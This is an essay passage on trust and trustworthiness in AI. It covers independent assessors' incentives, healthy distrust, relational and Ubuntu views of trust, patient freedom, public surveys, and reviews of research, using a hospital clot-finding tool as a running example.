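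METR, Apollo and Transluce care about their reputations and are probably much more honest than the Gujarat auditors were before the experiment, but they also want the company they assess to invite them back. A state could remove that incentive by assigning assessors to developers and paying them from a levy on the industry. Illinois lets each developer hire its own assessor, but could change this before the first audits in 2028. It would need enough qualified assessors, though, and few people understand frontier models without having worked for a company that builds them.

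Readers can learn something from the limits that assessors are allowed to disclose. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. One such refusal would mean little, but outsiders could learn a good deal about the company's judgement from a dozen refusals that all concerned how managers handled alerts, even without knowing what anyone had said.

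## What do both answers leave out?

Technical measures and good judgement both help the people who build, buy or supervise AI decide whether to rely on it, but many of the people AI affects never get to make that decision. A patient waiting for a scan result, for example, may not know that a program ranked her scan. The hospital chose the software, and a manager decided how many false alarms were tolerable. An assessor who works inside an AI company can tell regulators, buyers and journalists a good deal about the company's judgement, but the patient will probably never read the assessor's report and could do little about it if she did.

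### Risk for some people, danger for others

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished risks, which people take through their own decisions, from dangers, which come from outside. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a sixteenth-century sailor who chose to cross the Atlantic and so took the risk of capture by pirates. For a slave forced aboard the same ship, the pirates were a danger. Inventions can turn dangers into risks, at least for people who can use them. Once umbrellas are easy to get, someone who leaves his at home risks getting wet. But when a government takes the risk of building a nuclear power station, people living just across the border face a danger.

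A bank that uses lending software likewise takes a risk, while its applicants face a danger. Luhmann connected trust only with risk, so Paaßen and colleagues conclude that, from his perspective, it is meaningless to expect people to trust an AI system whose use they did not decide on. This seems slightly too simple, because choice comes in degrees. A patient with another hospital twenty minutes away has some choice, whereas the Australians who received false debts under Robodebt had almost none, because they had nowhere else to claim benefits.

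The people who decide can also be satisfied with a system that works badly for someone else. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A buyer whose customers were mostly lighter-skinned men would have seen few errors and had little reason to look for more. Paaßen and colleagues add that when a system works for people, they rarely notice what they are relying on, such as training data that happened to include enough people like them.

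### When distrust is the right response

Suppose a health insurer uses software to estimate each customer's risk of future illness, then raises premiums or refuses cover. Paaßen and colleagues think a customer could justifiably distrust this system even if independent agencies had certified that it met every requirement. The insurer would profit from overestimating her risk, she can't see how the software arrives at her score, and she may think no machine should make such a serious decision.

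An audit comparing past scores with later illnesses could show whether the insurer was overestimating, and a good explanation might address her concern about the secrecy, but no test could answer her objection to leaving the decision to a machine. The example also suggests a stronger reason for distrust. If she is likely to fall ill, an accurate score harms her more than a random one would, so making the software more accurate would leave her worse off. Calibrated trust doesn't account for this, because she would rather the system did not perform this task at all.

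In the recorded talk *A Democratic View on Trustworthy AI*, Stamboliev (2026) proposes shifting attention from users to citizens, and from what people expect of a system's output to which of their interests are protected. She draws on the political theorist Hardin, who argued, roughly, that a person is trustworthy to you if he has reason to treat your interests as part of his own. By that standard, the insurer is untrustworthy to its sickest customers unless the law or competition gives it a reason to care about them.

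Paaßen and colleagues call the customer's attitude healthy distrust. They define distrust as a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly emotional, towards a particular use of AI in a particular setting, and call it healthy when it is appropriate. Distrust can coexist with trust. For example, a doctor might trust a program to find clots, which it was trained to do, but distrust it about anything else on the scan.

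Some evidence suggests that distrust helps people think. Psychologists have found that people in a distrustful frame of mind consider more alternatives, and do better than trusting people in unusual situations where routine methods fail. But people in this frame of mind also tend to reject correct information. The psychologist Ruth Mayo therefore recommends pausing to ask whether a claim is accurate before accepting or rejecting it. This works only for people who already know something about the subject, so it is more useful to radiologists than to their patients.

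Anyone who doubts one thing has to rely on another. A doctor who questions a program's diagnosis relies on her own experience. A computer scientist with no medical training might question the same diagnosis because he has noticed an artefact in the image, and a patient might question it after reading about racial bias in medical software. Paaßen and colleagues consider distrust healthy only if it is based at least partly on what the technology does. This test is useful, but it favours people with the education or experience to pass it.

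Even well-founded distrust of AI software may not help someone who can't act on it. An employer may require staff to follow the software, and a welfare office may accept applications only through it. Paaßen and colleagues accept that individuals will often need help from institutions or regulators.

Paaßen and colleagues also consider the objection that healthy distrust will delay useful tools. Delay can do substantial harm. In the 2023 batch analysis, the software missed 37 fewer clots than the radiologists on duty. If a hospital saw as many patients in a year and the software performed equally well there, waiting six months would mean about 18 more missed clots. They reply that past cases of discrimination, surveillance and data theft, and a steady supply of overhyped proposals, justify taking the time to deliberate. That is convincing for software that accuses people of welfare fraud,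 because a false accusation can do lasting damage and the office can usually keep using its old methods in the meantime. It is less convincing for a clot-finding tool that has done well in local tests and can be switched off quickly.

### Trust as a relationship

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, describe trust as a moral relationship that people build, and sometimes have to repair, over time. They object to treating it as a property that engineers can design into a system and auditors can certify. An AI system indirectly connects its users with its developers, deployers and the lawmakers who regulate it. If a chatbot's designers deceptively encourage a lonely man to become attached to it, they have failed to treat him with honesty and respect, even though they have never met him.

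Amugongo and colleagues draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. They propose four principles:

- Communitarianism: the communities that a system will affect help to decide what it is for.
- Respect for others: developers respect everyone's dignity, including that of people with a reduced capacity to reason, and seek the consent of communities as well as individuals.
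- Integrity: developers do what is right even where no law requires it, for example by disclosing their training data.
- Design publicity: developers explain why they built the system as they did and which values it reflects, so that people can judge whether its decisions are justified.

Amugongo and colleagues illustrate these principles with software that advises doctors on prescribing antibiotics. Prompt treatment can save a patient with a serious infection, but unnecessary prescriptions help bacteria become resistant, which harms other patients later. Measuring the software's accuracy would not show how to balance these risks. They would therefore bring patients, clinicians, pharmacists and developers together to agree on what counts as success. The group might aim for fewer inappropriate prescriptions without longer delays in treatment, while checking that alerts did not overwhelm doctors.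 It would also help choose the data and decide what an explanation should contain. Once the software was in use, a committee representing everyone in the group would review it regularly, and the hospital could go back to the last stable version if an update gave bad advice.

Audits and a way to undo updates are familiar technical and organisational measures. The new element is who helps decide what the software should achieve. This change might improve prescribing or only add meetings, and the example can't show which. To find out, a health service could randomly assign clinics to have either mixed groups or managers set the software's goals, then compare prescriptions, delays and complaints.

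Members of a community also disagree with each other. The parents of a feverish child may want antibiotics at once, while a man whose last infection resisted treatment may want doctors to be much stricter about prescribing them. Amugongo and colleagues want patients to control the reuse of their own data without penalty, so they clearly don't mean to ignore individuals. But when a community consents to something that one of its members refuses, somebody has to decide whose answer counts.

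Confucianism, like Ubuntu, treats trust as something between people. *Beyond the algorithm* describes the Confucian virtue of *xin*, which is largely about keeping one's word and requires ethical judgement about when to do so. *Xin* is therefore hard to apply to a machine, which does not give its word to anyone.

### Should a patient care about freedom if the tool works?

Franke and Müller, in the last chapter of the volume by Bücker and colleagues, claim that EU documents reduce trust to reliability and leave out the freedom that trust involves. This claim needs some qualification, because the first requirement in the 2019 guidelines is human agency and oversight. But a list of properties a system should have can include freedom without making it part of trust. When a man trusts his partner, he leaves her free to act and accepts that she could let him down. The man in Kaminski's example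 had stopped doing this when he read his partner's diary.

A patient with a clot wants software to find it every time, so she has no reason to want the software to have this kind of freedom. She might well want her doctor to have it, because the doctor could then move her up the queue if she looked much worse than the software's grey marker suggested.

Her own freedom matters in a different way. If she arrives unconscious, she needs a correct diagnosis and can't choose anything. If she is awake and the software has correctly found a small clot, she may still have to decide whether to take a blood thinner, which could cause serious bleeding. An accurate tool can inform that decision, but it can't determine how much she should mind the danger of the clot compared with the danger of bleeding. Being free to ask for a second reading also protects her if the tool is wrong.

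Relying on a machine sometimes gives people more freedom. *Trust as a Solution to Human Vulnerability*, an ethical analysis of care robots, argues that trust in a technical helper can counter vulnerability and create new options. A woman who could get out of bed only when a carer arrived might be much freer with a robot that could lift her safely at any hour. That freedom would depend mostly on the robot's reliability.

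The clot-finding tool raises a problem that individual choice can't solve. A patient could refuse to let software examine her scan, but the hospital would still move flagged patients ahead of her, and she would lose any chance of being flagged herself. To have a real say, she would need to influence whether the hospital reorders the queue and how soon it reads the scans at the back. Patients can do that only together, for instance through representatives on the committee that buys the software.

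Illness also makes bargaining difficult. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, a report on an interdisciplinary expert workshop, says that different schools of ethics see trust as requiring a moral response to patients' vulnerability. It also cites Baier's concern about exploitation where power is unequal. A frightened patient may not know that a second reading is possible, or may not want to annoy the doctor by asking, so the hospital would have to offer one unprompted.

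So a patient should care about freedom even if the tool works, though in an emergency accuracy may reasonably matter much more. Freedom matters most when she has to choose between treatments, or when the tool works by giving one patient an advantage over another.

### Four views of the same hospital

Philosophers and engineers can agree that a hospital should be trustworthy while looking for quite different things when they visit it. *The epistemologies of trust*, by David Broniatowski and colleagues, names the four worldviews behind such differences. At the hospital with the clot-finding tool, their holders might look for the following:

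| Worldview | How it understands trust | Likely evidence at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Technocratic | Measurement | Rates of missed clots and false alarms in local tests |
| Relational | Agency and a social contract | Staff who answer patients' questions and admit mistakes |
| Critical | Something to set against power | Who chose the tool, who benefits from it, and whether patients can refuse it |
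| Pragmatic | "Pedestrian verification", or ordinary checking | Whether routine checks show that the tool helps with today's scans |

Alexa Alice Joubin, the paper's second author, holds the relational view. According to George Washington University's summary of her position, trust arises as users and applications interact, and people should create surroundings that encourage trustworthy behaviour. She also counts anthropomorphism, or treating machines as human, among the risks. A chatbot that apologised warmly for missing a clot might give a patient the impression of a relationship that only the hospital's staff could offer her.

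The technocratic and critical views would conflict if patients from a poor district asked the hospital to stop using the tool until they had been consulted. Suppose an independent test had shown that the tool missed few clots among patients from every district. Technocrats would say that the test answers the patients' worry and that stopping would delay somebody's diagnosis. Critics would say that the hospital chose which patients to compare and which errors to count, so the result mainly shows that the hospital met its own standard.

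Repeating the test would not help. The hospital could let the patients decide what to measure, and they might ask how often people from their district missed treatment because a faster result came with an appointment they could not reach. The answer could show whether their suspicion was correct. If the tool passed this test too, the hospital would still have to decide whether the patients could refuse it. Broniatowski and colleagues recommend a pluralistic approach that acknowledges such contradictions. This is sensible for researchers, but a hospital also needs to know who decides when the contradictions remain.

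### What the public says about trust

Surveys show what many people say, including those who will never sit on a hospital committee. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG's 2025 global study. Of these, 46% were willing to trust AI, which the study defined as being willing to rely on an AI system's output or share information with it. This definition is closer to reliance than to trust in the fuller sense.

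The public's trust in AI seems to depend more on institutions than on understanding the technology. In the 2023 edition of the study, which covered about 17,000 people in 17 countries, the strongest influence on trust was the belief that current laws and safeguards make AI safe and that the organisations developing and governing it can be relied on. This mattered more than how well people thought they understood AI. In the 2025 edition, 70% said that AI needed regulation, but only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. Some 83% said they would be more willing to trust a system given assurances such as human oversight, reliability monitoring or independent verification.

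These answers do not prove that better safeguards would increase trust. A trusting person may think well of both the law and the software without either belief causing the other. People can also tell a researcher they would like more protection without giving anything up for it. A better test would offer people the same medical chatbot with and without independent verification and compare how many used each version.

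People's answers also depend on what they think AI is being used for. Amugongo and colleagues report that participants trusted AI in healthcare more than AI that uses personal data, both in Gillespie's research and in a separate survey of Africans with an educational interest in AI. Medical AI almost always uses personal data, so some of the difference probably comes from people's trust in doctors, or from how alarming the words "personal data" sound.

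Surveys measure trust, not trustworthiness. In the 2025 study, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies, although many people in both groups use the same few chatbots. A 25-country survey published by the Pew Research Center in October 2025 found that 89% of people in India trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22% in Greece. Greece was covered by the EU's AI Act, one of the strictest AI laws in the world, while India had no general AI law. The Greeks may have had good reason to doubt that their government would enforce the Act, but nobody could rank the two countries' rules by how much people trusted them.

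A company could even use such surveys to gain trust it has not earned. If people find human oversight reassuring, a hospital can put "a doctor checks every result" on its website. Patients might then trust the tool more, whether or not the doctor catches its mistakes.

### Trust in everyone who talks about AI

Most people learn about AI from news reports, politicians and one another, and few ever see a test result. McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025), in *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, argue that public trust arises from interactions across a large network that includes media organisations, universities, government bodies and political figures as well as the AI industry. They think generative AI is a special case because it imitates human communication and adds to what people collectively believe. If people no longer know which photographs or experts to believe, they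 will probably also struggle to agree about AI.

This helps explain why Greeks and Indians can answer so differently about similar technology. But McIntyre and colleagues also argue that policymakers who want trustworthy AI must first combat the "post-truth" political crisis and restore public trust in democratic institutions. That order seems wrong for a hospital, which can test its software and answer patients' questions this year, regardless of national politics. It also risks treating trust as the goal. Greater confidence in government could lead people to trust AI more, but it wouldn't make the software miss fewer clots.

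Governments might make better progress by giving people reasons to trust particular claims. A public register of medical AI, for example, could show who had tested each product, on which patients, and what happened to complaints. Journalists and their readers could then check a company's claims for themselves. People who distrust the government might also distrust the register, so it would help to let outside researchers check a sample of the entries.

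### What researchers have studied

Researchers also confuse trust with trustworthiness, according to *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, the 2025 review of papers from the AI ethics conferences AIES and FAccT. The reviewers searched papers published since 2018 for the word "trustworthiness". They found 241, removed six short abstracts, screened the rest, and kept 43 that contributed to understanding trustworthiness. To check their method, three reviewers independently classified a quarter of the papers. Their agreement was 0.62 at first and 0.91 after they discussed their differences, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

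Several of the 43 papers assessed trustworthiness by giving people questionnaires or counting how often they agreed with the AI. Both methods measure trust rather than trustworthiness. In 34 papers, the reviewers found no explicit attempt to verify or validate the trustworthiness being studied.

The reviewers also recorded whose trust each paper was about. Twenty papers were about the trust of a system's users, 12 about that of citizens, and the other 11 about that of developers, designers, practitioners or public administrators. Fewer than a third of the papers were about citizens, but these figures can't show exactly how often researchers studied people affected by a system's decisions, because users may be affected too.

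The reviewers' counts don't support their complaint about a technical focus as clearly as one might expect. Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers and accountability in 12, while robustness came up in four and reliability and safety in only three each. Accountability is largely a social matter, and transparency can mean publishing a policy as well as making a model easier to understand.

They also used software to sort all 235 papers by vocabulary:

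| Main vocabulary | Papers |
|---|---|
| Transparency, accountability and the public | 85 |
| Explanations and human decisions | 72 |
| Fairness and bias | 49 |
| Ethics and norms | 29 |

None of these groups is purely technical, but a paper about fairness may be entirely statistical, so vocabulary is a rough guide to a paper's approach. The search would also have missed papers about discrimination or surveillance that never use the word "trustworthiness", and people who write about AI from the point of view of those it harms may not find the word useful.

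*Between map and maze* reviews 82 papers on trust in healthcare AI. Of these, 66 left out the wider system of people, institutions and technology in which trust develops, and concentrated on principles, technical distinctions, or ways of measuring and adjusting trust. The other 16 treated trust as a relationship or a process, such as a series of negotiations.

The reviewers would keep principles and measurements, which they compare to a map that offers guidance but leaves out much of what people meet in practice. The count does not show that the 66 papers were wrong, since a study of how to measure trust can reasonably leave out the setting where patients receive care. But a hospital trying to learn why its patients accepted one tool and refused another would have far fewer studies to draw on.
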